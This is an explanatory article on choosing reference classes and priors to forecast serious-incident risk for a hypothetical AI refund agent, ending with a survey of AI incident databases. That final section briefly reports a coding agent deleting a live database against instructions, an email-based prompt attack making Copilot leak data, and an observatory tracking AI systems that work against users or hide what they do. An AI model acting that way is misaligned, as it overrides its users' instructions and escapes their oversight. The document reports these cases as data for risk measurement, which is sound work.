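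A subtler version occurs when the outcome influences which class someone picks. Suppose that, before release, a forecaster thinks the refund agent is equally likely to behave like the chatbots or like the money-moving agents. The estimated probability of an incident in the first deployment is the average of the two priors' means, or 5.9%. The 30 clean deployments are about eleven times as probable under the chatbots' prior, so the weight on the chatbots should rise from 50% to 92%, and the estimate falls to 1.5%. A manager who reacts to the same record by switching entirely to the chatbots reports 1.0%. That figure is too low because the clean deployments are good evidence that the agent resembles the chatbots but do not rule out that it resembles the money-moving agents.

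The starting weights matter more than that difference suggests. A critic who gave the chatbots only a 10% chance of being the right comparison would end up at 3.8% after the same 30 deployments. If the weights weren't written down before release, nobody can check whether the manager started at 50% or chose that figure afterwards.

A failure shifts the weights more than a success does. If the agent's first deployment brings a serious incident, the forecaster who started with equal weights should put 90% of the weight on the money-moving agents and estimate the risk in the next deployment at 11.1%. A critic who switches to that class completely gets 12.1%, so in this example choosing the class after a failure does little damage. The damage is much greater if the critic builds a new class around the details of the failure, such as agents that overpaid a customer in their first week. Like the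 class of dachshunds that died before twelve, that class is useless for prediction because its rate is 100% by construction.

### Classes that nobody thought of in time

Sometimes a forecaster has known a record for years and only later sees that it is relevant. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour described the difficulty this causes for Bayesians, which philosophers call the problem of old evidence. His best-known example is the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that it shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the shift, physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But a person who already knows a fact gives it a probability of 1, and conditioning on it then changes nothing, so on a literal reading of Bayes' rule the orbit could not have supported Einstein's theory.

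Suppose an engineer at the company has long known that call-centre staff with authority to pay refunds often give in to persistent callers. After the release, she realises that the refund agent may do the same. The staff's record has not changed, so she has no new data to condition on, but her estimate should still change. Philosophers have offered two main replies to Glymour. One is to ask what probability she would have given without knowing the record, and then to update that probability on the record. The other is to treat her discovery of the connection as the new evidence.

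Both replies let her use the record, but they require probabilities that nobody held at the time. She has to work out what she would have believed without knowing a fact she already knows, and she may also know which answer her employer wants. The problem of old evidence is therefore a reason to allow classes chosen afterwards, but also to distrust the weight people give them.

The rule is simpler for data that are merely old. In his 2013 article, Senn writes that a prior must be what a person would bet on now, and that what matters is when the person observes the data, not when somebody collected them. If the company finds an archive of 2024 deployments that it had never seen, it can update on it like any other new data.

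Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, observe that a prior should in theory come before the model of the data, but that statisticians often choose it with that model in view. They think this is reasonable because the data determine which features of a prior matter. If 40 of 75 trials succeed, most priors lead to similar conclusions, but if all 75 succeed, the conclusions depend heavily on the prior. Gelman and colleagues add that this does not mean the prior should depend explicitly on the measured data.

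One example is a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among other children, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With a flat prior, this gives a 99.2% probability that the effect is real. But the share of girls usually differs between human groups by half a percentage point or less, and a prior that takes this into account shrinks the estimate to less than a hundredth of a point. Someone who noticed the problem only after seeing the absurd result would still be right to change the prior, because the knowledge of how much the share of girls usually varies does not come from the survey.

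The same test applies to the refund agent. Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives a 50% probability that more than half of all deployments will bring a serious incident, which nobody at the company believes. The company could replace this prior after seeing its records, as long as the reason would have been just as good had the records come out differently. Replacing it because the estimate was above 5% would fail the test.

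### Searching for a class, with or without meaning to

A manager who hopes for a low figure may still have picked the best available comparison, but stopping the search once a class gives that figure can bias the prior. Suppose that agents which move money have a true incident rate of 10% per deployment, and that the company can sort their records into classes of 60 deployments. Starting from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a class gives an estimate below the company's 5% limit if it has two incidents or fewer, which happens about 5% of the time. A manager who can try ten separate classes has a 42% chance of finding at least one that passes. That chance would be lower if the classes shared deployments, because they would tend to pass or fail together.

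The manager's prior can be biased even if he or she tries only one class. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the same bias can arise when a researcher does only one analysis, if different data would have led to a different one. In American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), they discuss several published studies in which they see no sign of deliberate searching. One reported that ovulation made single women more likely to support Barack Obama and married women more likely to support Mitt Romney. The researchers' theory fitted this pattern, but it would also have fitted an effect on all women together, and other explanations would have fitted the opposite pattern. In these studies, each choice seemed natural given the data, so the researchers did not notice that they were making one.

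Another of their cases shows how large the resulting error can be. The psychologist Brian Nosek and two colleagues found that political extremists were more likely than moderates to see shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the experiment with a large new sample and an analysis fixed in advance. The repeat had a 99% chance of reaching statistical significance if their first estimate was right, but it produced a p-value of 0.59, which is no evidence of an effect.

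The refund agent example has the same kind of forking path. A manager looks at the table once, sees 1% for the chatbots, and chooses them as the class because the new agent does the same job. If the rates had been 10% for the chatbots and 1% for the agents that move money, the manager might just as sincerely have chosen the second class because the new agent can make payments. One way to check for this bias is to swap the two rates and ask whether the argument for the chosen class would still persuade the person making it.

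Gelman and Loken's argument concerns p-values, which depend on what would have happened with other data, so a strict Bayesian could reply that it does not apply. Gelman has argued both sides. In a 2014 blog post, *In one of life's horrible ironies*, he discussed the forking-paths paper alongside one he had co-written in 2012, *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. In American Scientist, Gelman and Loken recommend analysing all the relevant comparisons rather than one, and say that multilevel (or hierarchical) models can deal with the problem, though not easily. They consider preregistration (fixing the analysis beforehand) impractical for much work with data that researchers already know well. Dawid's defence also depends on analysing all the relevant comparisons. A forecaster who lets the data guide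 the choice of a single class leaves out the others, and a Bayesian calculation that omits them has the same bias.

### When an interested party shows only one class

An insurer or regulator often sees only the reference class that the company chose to present. Suppose the company reports that similar agents at airlines had 2 serious incidents in 200 deployments. The figure may be accurate, but a reader who takes it at face value assumes that the company would have presented the airlines' record whatever it contained.

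The economist Paul Milgrom analysed this situation in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot lie, and the buyer can tell when he is concealing something. Milgrom proved that the salesman then discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything missing. If airlines, hotels and retailers had good records, a company would show all three, because leaving one out would suggest that the missing record was terrible.

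Milgrom's second version of the model is closer to the insurer's position. The buyer can take in only some of the data, say one record out of five. The salesman shows the most favourable one, and the buyer concludes that the other four are no better. The insurer should likewise treat the airlines' 2 incidents as the lowest of five counts. If the five industries share one rate, the best estimate is the rate at which a lowest count of 2 is most probable. Replacing the 4 in F with an unknown mean, the insurer looks for the mean that maximises

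[1 − F(1)]^5 − [1 − F(2)]^5.

The corrected estimate is about 4 incidents in 200 deployments, or 2%, twice the rate the company reported. The same correction applies to the figure from a critic who shows only the banks, with 6 incidents in 200. Knowing that this is the highest of five records lowers the estimate from 3% to about 1.9%. An insurer who knows how each side selected its evidence would reach almost the same estimate from either.

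The correction depends on how many classes the company could have shown, which the insurer may not know. If there were twenty, a lowest count of 2 would imply a rate of about 2.9%. If the company had only the airlines' record, 1% would be right. This uncertainty helps the company, because the insurer can't tell a hidden unfavourable record from one that never existed.

Asking for more evidence may not be enough. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies a sender whose audience cannot verify whether data are missing or how much data the sender saw. The sender's best strategy is roughly to claim that things are somewhat better than they are, and to supply a lot of data that look as they would if the claim were true. The company could show airlines, hotels and retailers, with 2, 3 and 4 incidents. This would look like ordinary variation around 1.5%, and more honest than a single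 class with no incidents. Limiting the company's discretion can help. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) shows that, under certain conditions, rules limiting what an informed party may choose to disclose make the disclosures more informative.

Real readers are also less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites recent evidence that people correct for selection, but not enough. The paper examines what happens when two opposed parties each disclose evidence to someone who averages what they show. This works well in the five-industry example because both sides can search the same records. The lowest rate averages 0.9% and the highest 3.2%, so the midpoint is about 2.1%, close to the true 2%. If the critic can get only one industry's record, picked at random, the midpoint falls to about 1.5%.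 If the classes really differ, as the chatbots and the money-moving agents do, averaging 1% and 10% gives 5.5%, which is the rate of neither class and may not be close to the refund agent's.

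## Statistical methods that use several classes or assume less

A plain average of the chatbots' 1% and the money-moving agents' 10% ignores how many deployments each figure is based on and how closely each class resembles the refund agent. There are better statistical methods for handling several classes, or doubts about one. Hierarchical models, power priors, mixtures and model averaging each produce a single estimate, while imprecise probability gives a range. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a few defensible beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else. With every one of these methods, the conclusion about whether the refund agent meets the company's 5% limit depends on a setting that the 472 recorded deployments do little to determine.

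### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model treats the classes as related but not identical. Each class has its own incident rate, and all the rates come from a common distribution, which the model estimates from every class together. Suppose the common distribution is Beta(mκ, (1−m)κ). Its mean, m, is the average rate across kinds of deployment, and κ (kappa) measures how alike the kinds are. Given m and κ, the estimate for a class with y incidents in n deployments is

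(y + mκ) / (n + κ) = [n/(n + κ)] × (y/n) + [κ/(n + κ)] × m.

This is the usual beta update, with the average across classes as the prior mean. If κ is close to 0, each class's estimate depends almost entirely on its own data, and if κ is very large, all the classes get nearly the same rate. Values in between give partial pooling. With κ = 30, the data from the 400 chatbots get 93% of the weight in their estimate, and the data from the 60 money-moving agents get 67%. The data from the company's own twelve releases get only 29%, so their estimate rises from 0% to 2.8%.

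Engineers developed the idea for nuclear power plants, where a component may never have failed at the plant they are assessing. Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, used Bayes' theorem twice, once to build a "generic" distribution of failure rates and once to specialise it to a particular machine. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, review the version behind ZEDB, a German database of failures at nuclear plants. Let λ₀ be the failure rate at the plant of interest, X₀ the number of failures there, and q the unknown parameters of the common distribution. Then

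p(λ₀ | all data) ∝ P(X₀ | λ₀) × ∫ p(λ₀ | q) × L(q) × p(q) dq,

where L(q) is the probability of the other plants' records for a given q. The other plants affect the estimate only through what they reveal about q. If an engineer already knew q, they would add nothing, just as the other nine drugs added nothing in Senn's simulation.

The last factor, p(q), is the hyperprior, a prior for the parameters of the prior. Bunea and colleagues point out that longer observation makes the estimate of each plant's rate more precise but does not increase the number of plants, so with only about ten plants the hyperprior still affects the results however long engineers observe the plants. Their calculations with seven versions of the model show how much this can matter. For twelve plants with 18 failures between them, the versions gave median failure rates for the plant of interest that differed by a factor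 of about 1.6. For three plants with a single failure, the medians ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0002 per hour, a factor of 6.5.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, found the same weakness when analysing data on coaching for an American university entrance test. With results from eight schools, a flat prior on the standard deviation between schools worked well. With only three of those schools, the same prior allowed differences between schools that were implausibly large for a test scored from 200 to 800. He used his knowledge of the test to choose a different prior that made very large differences unlikely. He recommends the flat prior only for about five or more groups.

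The refund agent has three reference classes. In the table below, each row fixes κ and uses the m that best fits the three records. The last column gives the probability of the records relative to their probability in the best row.

| κ | Average rate, m | Chatbots | Money-moving agents | Own releases | Relative fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.8% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 2.5% | 0.81 |
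| 30 | 3.9% | 1.2% | 8.0% | 2.8% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.55 |

If the forecaster regards the refund agent as a fourth kind of deployment, exchangeable with the other three, the agent's estimated probability of an incident is m, which ranges from 3.0% to 9.8%. The records are at most about 2.5 times as likely under one row as under another. A full Bayesian analysis would average over κ instead of fixing it, but the answer would depend heavily on the prior for κ.

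Partial pooling keeps the managers from discarding the money-moving agents and the critic from discarding the chatbots, but they still have to decide where the new agent belongs. The estimate is above 5% in every row if they agree that it is a money-moving agent, but can be above or below 5% if they call it a new kind.

Data on more chatbots would hardly help, because the missing information is how much kinds of deployment differ. Short records from ten more kinds of deployment would be more useful than records from another thousand chatbots. Evidence other than incident counts can also be used. *Predicting low-probability/high-consequence events* describes a two-stage procedure that combines up to five types of data. It illustrates the procedure with a hypothetical dam, for which the evidence includes an engineering analysis and the history of American dam failures.

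### Discounting an old record

A forecaster may think that the chatbots' record is relevant but that 400 chatbots should not count as 400 refund agents. A power prior discounts the old record by raising its likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1:

prior for π ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a × starting prior.

Medical statisticians use power priors to borrow information from earlier trials, weighting the old data by a number a between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the old data have no influence, and at a = 1 they count in full. According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, the effect is like adding a × n of the n earlier patients to the new study. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows a simple calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, which multiplies both old counts by a and adds the results to the parameters of the starting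 beta distribution.

At one tenth weight, the chatbots' 4 incidents and 396 clean deployments become 0.4 and 39.6. Starting from Beta(0.5, 0.5), the prior is Beta(0.9, 40.1), with a mean of 0.9/41, or 2.2%. This is twice the 1.1% that the full record gives, even though there is no new evidence against chatbots, because the starting distribution has a mean of 50% and matters more when the record has less weight. Starting from Beta(1, 1) would give 3.3%.

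More usefully, the estimate responds faster to data from the new agent. If the agent has 3 serious incidents in its first 30 deployments, the estimate rises to 5.5% with the chatbots at one-tenth weight, but only to 1.7% with them at full weight.

The forecaster can also use power priors, which give each class its own weight. If the chatbots get a weight of 0.1 and the company's own releases get a weight of 1, the estimate is 4.7% when the money-moving agents are weighted at 0.5 and 6.1% when they are weighted at 1. It crosses the company's 5% limit at a weight of about 0.58, and the forecaster would struggle to justify choosing 0.5 over 0.6. Power priors replace an all-or-nothing choice between classes with a choice of weights, which leaves more room to adjust the estimate. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* calls the difficulty of choosing the weight the major criticism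 of the method.

Analysts can treat the weight as unknown and estimate it from how well the old and new data agree, but *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) shows that this works poorly when the data do agree. In two trials of a drug for diarrhoea, the outcome of interest occurred in 70.9% of patients in the earlier trial and 71.5% in the later one, yet this near-perfect match barely changed a uniform prior on the weight. The paper also proves that even perfect agreement between two trials of unlimited size would turn a uniform prior into something close to Beta(1.5, 1), which raises the average weight from 0.5 to only 0.6.

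Pawel and colleagues suggest the same explanation that applies to hierarchical models: the number of data sets matters, and here there are only two. Disagreement between them does lower the weight, and *ANPP* (2024), a proposal for borrowing from several earlier data sets, cites a proof that any discrepancy eventually drives the weight to zero. The company's more basic problem is that it has no new data to compare before release, so it has to choose the weight by judgment.

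### Allowing for the wrong class

A power prior discounts the old record by the same amount whatever the new agent does. A robust mixture prior combines the prior the forecaster believes in with a vague one, in case the first is wrong. It keeps the old record at nearly full strength while the new agent behaves as expected, and discounts it heavily if the agent does not.

Suppose the forecaster puts 80% of the weight on the chatbots' prior, Beta(4.5, 396.5), and 20% on a uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1). The agent then has 3 incidents in 30 deployments. The probability of that record under each component is

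chatbots: C(30,3) × B(7.5, 423.5) / B(4.5, 396.5) ≈ 0.0062

uniform: 1/31 ≈ 0.0323,

where C(30,3) = 4,060 is the number of ways to choose which three deployments have incidents, and B is the beta function, which scales a beta distribution so that its probabilities add up to 1. The uniform component gives 1/31 because it makes every count from 0 to 30 equally likely. Bayes' rule then updates the weights:

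weight on chatbots = (0.8 × 0.0062) / (0.8 × 0.0062 + 0.2 × 0.0323) ≈ 43%.

Within each component the usual beta updating applies. The chatbots' prior becomes Beta(7.5, 423.5), with a mean of 1.7%, and the uniform becomes Beta(4, 28), with a mean of 12.5%. The overall estimate is

0.43 × 1.7% + 0.57 × 12.5% ≈ 7.8%.

Without the mixture, the forecaster would still estimate 1.7% after an agent had failed in a tenth of its deployments. If the 30 deployments had produced no failures, the weight on the chatbots would have risen to 99% and the estimate would have been 1.1%, almost the same as without the mixture. The mixture therefore corrects much of the error if the chatbots were the wrong class, with little effect on the estimate if they were the right one.

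The mixture is less helpful before release. The uniform component has a weight of 20% and a mean of 50%, so it adds 10 percentage points to the estimate, which starts at 10.9%. The company could not release the agent under its own policy. It might cut the uniform component's weight to 5%, which lowers the starting estimate to 3.6%. But the estimate after 3 incidents in 30 deployments would then be 4.1% instead of 7.8%, and the company could keep releasing an agent that had already failed three times. The records don't determine which weight is right. The forecaster no longer has to be certain about the class, but still has to decide how uncertain to be, preferably before the agent's first incident.

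### Averaging over classes

Bayesian model averaging treats each class as a possible model of the new agent and weights the class's estimate by the probability that the class is the right comparison. The forecaster who began with equal weights on the chatbots and the money-moving agents, and shifted them as the agent's record came in, was averaging two models. With equal weights on all three classes, the estimate before release is (1.1% + 10.7% + 3.8%)/3, or 5.2%. After 30 deployments without an incident, it falls to 1.4%. After 3 incidents in 30 deployments, it rises to 9.7%, with 74% of the weight on the money-moving agents, 24% on the company's own releases and 2% on the chatbots.

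The estimate from equal weights depends on how someone divides the classes. Suppose the managers divide the chatbots into those for retailers and those for airlines, with 2 incidents in 200 deployments each. Each half has a prior mean of 1.2%. The list now has four classes, and equal weights give 4.2%, so the company can release the agent. If the critic instead divides the money-moving agents into two groups with 3 incidents in 30 deployments each, equal weights give 6.9%. The total incidents and deployments are the same in both cases. Setting the weights for the broad classes first, then dividing a class's weight among its parts when it is split, largely prevents this, but someone still has to decide which classes are broad.

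Before release, the average also cannot exceed the highest estimate on the list, so if an agent that both handles complaints and pays refunds is more dangerous than anything in the records, the average will be too low whatever the weights. A vague class for "none of these" would allow for that possibility, but its weight raises the same difficulty as the uniform component in the mixture.

A hierarchical model treats the new agent as a new kind of deployment and bases its prediction on how much the known kinds vary. Model averaging assumes that the agent resembles one of the listed classes and estimates which one. Neither assumption is clearly right for an agent that combines features of two classes.

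### Reporting the whole range

A forecaster who has no good reason to choose particular weights for the classes can use imprecise probability, which represents beliefs with a set of priors instead of one. The forecaster then reports the lowest and highest probabilities that the set allows. If the candidate classes are the chatbots, the money-moving agents and the company's own releases, the probability of a serious incident in the refund agent's first deployment is between 1.1% and 10.7%.

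Any weighted average of the estimates from the same three priors lies within this range. The forecaster updates the range by applying Bayes' rule to each prior separately. The range is 1.0% to 7.1% after 30 deployments without an incident, and 1.7% to 10.4% after 3 incidents in 30 deployments.

Reporting a range makes it harder for the manager to get a reassuring answer by picking one class, because the range must also include the unfavourable classes. But the critic can widen the range by adding a very small class. One with only 1 incident in 5 deployments would raise the upper end to 25%. The forecaster therefore needs a rule for leaving out classes that are too small or too unlike the new agent, and people can dispute that rule just as they could dispute the choice of one class.

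The usual objection is that a wide range may not guide a decision. This one contains the company's 5% limit, as did the range from Thorn's reasoning. An insurer who would pay $1 million for a serious incident could justify charging anything from about $11,000 to $107,000 per deployment to cover the expected cost. One response is to act on the worst case, which would mean not releasing the agent and charging the highest premium. Another is to choose a point between the two ends, but that means choosing a weight after all. The company would release the agent only if it put less than about 41% of the weight on the upper end.

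The objection is weaker when the whole range falls on one side of the limit. With a limit of 15%, the estimates from all three classes would allow release, and with a limit of 0.5%, none would. In either case, the managers and the critic could stop arguing about classes. If the limit lies inside the range, the company learns that its decision depends on the choice of class, which it would not have learned from a single figure.

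The statistician Peter Walley proposed a way to estimate a range for the incident rate without a reference class. A common version starts with every beta prior that carries the weight of two deployments, whatever its mean. After y incidents in n deployments, the estimate runs from y/(n+2) to (y+2)/(n+2). For the refund agent, the range is 0% to 100% before the first deployment and 0% to 6.3% after 30 clean deployments. The upper end falls below 5% after 39 clean deployments. Because the method uses no reference class, it ignores any evidence the company could have drawn from earlier systems.

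### Stating a few beliefs and assuming the worst

Lorenzo Strigini, Bev Littlewood, Peter Bishop and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for safety-critical systems such as the software that protects nuclear reactors. Its starting point is that an engineer can rarely justify a complete prior distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that writing one down adds assumptions that nobody has evidence for, and that these can dominate the conclusion when failures are few. They ask the engineer for two beliefs instead:

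- With probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than some engineering target ε.
- The failure rate is certainly no lower than some small value p_l, because even a perfect design can suffer events such as a burst tyre.

Infinitely many priors fit these two beliefs. The method searches them for the one that gives the least confidence in the claim that the engineer wants to make, namely that the rate is no higher than p. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior puts all its probability on just two rates. It gives probability θ to a rate x₁ that meets the target and probability 1−θ to a rate x₃ that misses it. After k failures in n trials, the engineer's confidence in the claim is therefore at least

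θ x₁^k (1−x₁)^(n−k) / [θ x₁^k (1−x₁)^(n−k) + (1−θ) x₃^k (1−x₃)^(n−k)],

provided that p is higher than ε. The values of x₁ and x₃ depend on the data. If there have been no failures, x₁ is the target itself and x₃ is the claimed limit p. The worst case is then a system that either only just meets its target or only just fails the claim, since those two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart by testing. If p is no higher than ε, the guaranteed confidence is zero, so no amount of testing can support a claim stronger than the original target.

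The first column below shows the company's prior confidence that the refund agent's incident rate is at most 1%. The second shows how many clean deployments the company would need to be 95% sure that the rate is below 5%.

| Prior confidence, θ | Clean deployments needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19 |
| 50% | 72 |
| 10% | 125 |

The classical formula, which uses no prior, requires 59. A conservative method can thus require less testing than a classical one if the prior confidence is strong. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. They asked how far a car would have to drive without a death to give 95% confidence that it was as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The classical answer is 275 million miles. An engineer who was 90% sure beforehand that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million, and one who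 was only 10% sure would need 476 million.

The result therefore depends on θ, which Zhao and colleagues suggest basing on the fraction of similar systems that, having passed similar checks, later proved free of safety faults. They would then adjust that figure to be cautious. The fraction is a base rate, so it depends on which systems count as similar. The chatbots' prior gives about a 47% probability that the rate is at most 1%, while the money-moving agents' prior gives almost none. Conservative Bayesian inference removes the need to choose the shape of the prior, but choosing θ still requires choosing a reference class.

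A prior that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another. Suppose the company is 90% sure that the rate is at most 1%. For the claim that the rate is below 5%, the most conservative prior puts the other 10% of the probability at a rate of just over 5%. Under that prior, the chance of an incident in the first deployment is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%. But the company's beliefs also allow a 10% probability that the agent fails every time, which would make the chance 10.9%. The company's policy limits the chance of an incident to 5%, so an analyst who used the first prior would wrongly approve the release. To meet the limit before release, the company would have to be 96% sure that the rate was at most 1%.

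The confidence this method guarantees can drop sharply once failures occur. Suppose θ is 50% and the lowest possible rate is 0.01%. After 100 clean deployments, the company could be at least 98% confident that the refund agent's rate is below 5%. With one incident among the 100, the guaranteed confidence falls to 24%, although the observed rate is only 1%. Under the worst prior, an agent that meets its target now has almost no incidents, so even one is strong evidence that the agent misses it. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect for cars. In a case with 43 deaths, their method required 79 billion miles to support a claim that needed 6.4 billion under a uniform prior. They defend the difference as in the interest of public safety.

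### Carrying a record over to a new version

Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to assess how far an old system's record supports a new one. The engineer states a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old. If φ is 100%, every mile driven by the old version counts for the new one. If φ is 99% and the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the new version needs to drive about 19 million more to reach the same confidence. At 80% it needs about 170 million more, well over twice the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch.

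Zhao and colleagues explain that the old version's good record appears to make matters worse because the engineer starts with different beliefs about the two versions. The engineer had direct reasons to be 90% sure that the old version met its target, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. They advise against simply discarding the old record, but think it is informative to compare the results with and without it. For an AI company that replaces its model every few months, φ is the belief that matters most, and twelve clean releases of earlier products provide no evidence about whether the next one is an improvement.

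### Treating the system as a black box

All these calculations use a single failure rate per mile for the car, whatever the road or weather. Popov (2025) objects in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that a car tested mainly on quiet motorways may look safe and then fail in city traffic. He proposes a model with a separate accident rate for each driving condition and a distribution for how often the car meets each one.

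In Popov's main example, which uses invented numbers, cars drive 500 miles in five conditions without an accident. Before the test, there is a 41% probability that the overall accident rate is at most 0.2% per mile. Conservative Bayesian inference raises this to 54%, but Popov's model lowers it to 36%. The cars drove many of their test miles in the most dangerous condition, so his model raises that condition's expected share of future driving from 10% to 23%, which outweighs the absence of accidents.

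Popov concludes that the supposedly conservative method can be too optimistic, but his example supports a narrower conclusion. His model becomes more pessimistic because it treats the test routes as evidence of where customers will drive. If the testers deliberately chose difficult roads, their routes are weak evidence about customers, and a clean record on those roads should be reassuring. His model also assumes that a clean record in one condition is no evidence about the others, which he admits is a strong assumption. His basic objection still holds, because conservative Bayesian inference takes the worst case over priors for a single constant rate, so it offers no protection if the rate depends on conditions and the conditions change.

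The refund agent could run into the same problem. Suppose its incident rate is 1% at shops that sell cheap goods and 10% at shops that sell expensive ones, but nobody knows this. The company first tries the agent at 30 shops that sell cheap goods, where it has a 74% chance of causing no incidents, and then offers it to equal numbers of both kinds, where the average rate is 5.5%. Estimating a separate rate for each kind of shop would show that the company has no data from shops that sell expensive goods. But someone would have to choose to divide the shops by price rather than by number of complaints or size of business, and each division would sort the agent's own record into different reference classes.

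## What AI incident databases can and cannot supply

The refund agent's invented records have an advantage over almost every real one: they include the deployments in which nothing went wrong. Public sources on AI incidents list failures, and only those that somebody noticed and published. How many they list depends on three quantities:

expected reports = incident rate × exposure × probability that someone reports an incident.

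Forecasters want the incident rate, but Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a rising incident count may reflect wider use or more reporting rather than a higher rate.

### The main sources in late 2026

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* cover AI of every kind. The Agent Incident Registry covers only AI agents and other autonomous systems. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) set out its rules in *The Agent Incident Registry*. The Loss of Control Observatory looks for AI systems that slip out of their users' control. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method.

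| Source | What counts | How an event enters | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | People submit reports, and editors group those about the same event | Numbering had reached 1697 by September 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Actual harm ("incidents") and possible harm ("hazards") | Software collects and classifies news stories | About 18,912 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |
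| Agent Incident Registry | Harm caused by an agent, or a weakness that someone has demonstrated in one | A curator needs a working link and a supporting quotation | 487 records by early September 2026 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Signs that an AI system worked against its user's wishes or hid what it was doing | Researchers search the social network X for screenshots and shared chats, and keep those scoring at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 1,664 incidents by August 2026 |

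The AIAAIC Repository also covers controversies about algorithms and automation. Its definition includes potential harm but requires that an event has become public (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Its editors choose the entries by hand and take suggestions from the public. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to rate incidents from the AI Incident Database for 13 types of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic (MIT, *Harm Taxonomy*). It adds no events of its own. One incident can fall under several types of harm, so adding up the counts for each type would count it more than once.

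The OECD's total is about eleven times the AI Incident Database's and is growing much faster. An earlier copy of the OECD page showed a total of about 17,048 in mid-September, so the monitor added nearly 1,900 entries in eight weeks. Its software includes items that few people would call events. One incident from November 2026 is a survey in which 19.1% of American workers replaced by AI said their employers had later asked them back. Another is a report that more than 80% of social-engineering attacks now use AI. The monitor also lists Norway's limits on new data centres as a hazard, because the centres might cause power shortages.

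### One event or many

Sidhu and colleagues list the counting unit among the field's open problems. Nobody has settled whether a recurring failure, or one model harming people in many separate deployments, counts as one incident or many. The AI Incident Database's additions for May to July 2026, listed in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), show how much the unit can vary. The database uses one incident number for the chat service Discord's moderation software, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, but separate numbers for two delivery robots that crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is one entry in the monitor but represents more than 300 incidents that the Observatory logged in July.

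The choice can determine whether the company releases the refund agent. Suppose that the six incidents among the 60 money-moving deployments all came from one flaw in a shared model. An archive might reasonably record them as a single incident. If the company still divided by 60 deployments, the prior would be Beta(1.5, 59.5), with a mean of 2.5% instead of 10.7%. The estimate would fall below the 5% limit even though the same six clients had lost money. The numerator and denominator need the same unit, and a mismatch is easy to miss when the incident and deployment counts come from different sources.

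Kumar and colleagues take more care over this than most. They began with 602 candidate records, merged 115 duplicates, and separated realised harm from demonstrated weaknesses. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. That record counts as a demonstration because nobody documented any harm to a customer.

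| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. This percentage depends mostly on how many demonstrations researchers published. Another 200 harmless demonstrations would lower it to 27% without making any agent safer.

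Someone assessing the refund agent might also compare records in the same registry by the system's level of autonomy. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, realised harm occurred in 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems but in only 8% of those involving systems that need a person's approval. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this difference as an effect of autonomy. The approval group consists almost entirely of disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm whatever the system. A few publishers also have a large effect on the harm figures. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, and none of the 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the overall share with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

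### Narrower definitions in law

Laws that require developers to report incidents define them more narrowly than the archives do. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main ones. The EU's AI Act concerns "serious incidents", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
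- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act requires disruption of critical infrastructure to be reported within 2 days, deaths within 10 days and other serious incidents within 15 days. It does not require near misses to be reported.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models. Its "critical safety incidents" are:

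- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, if death or injury results;
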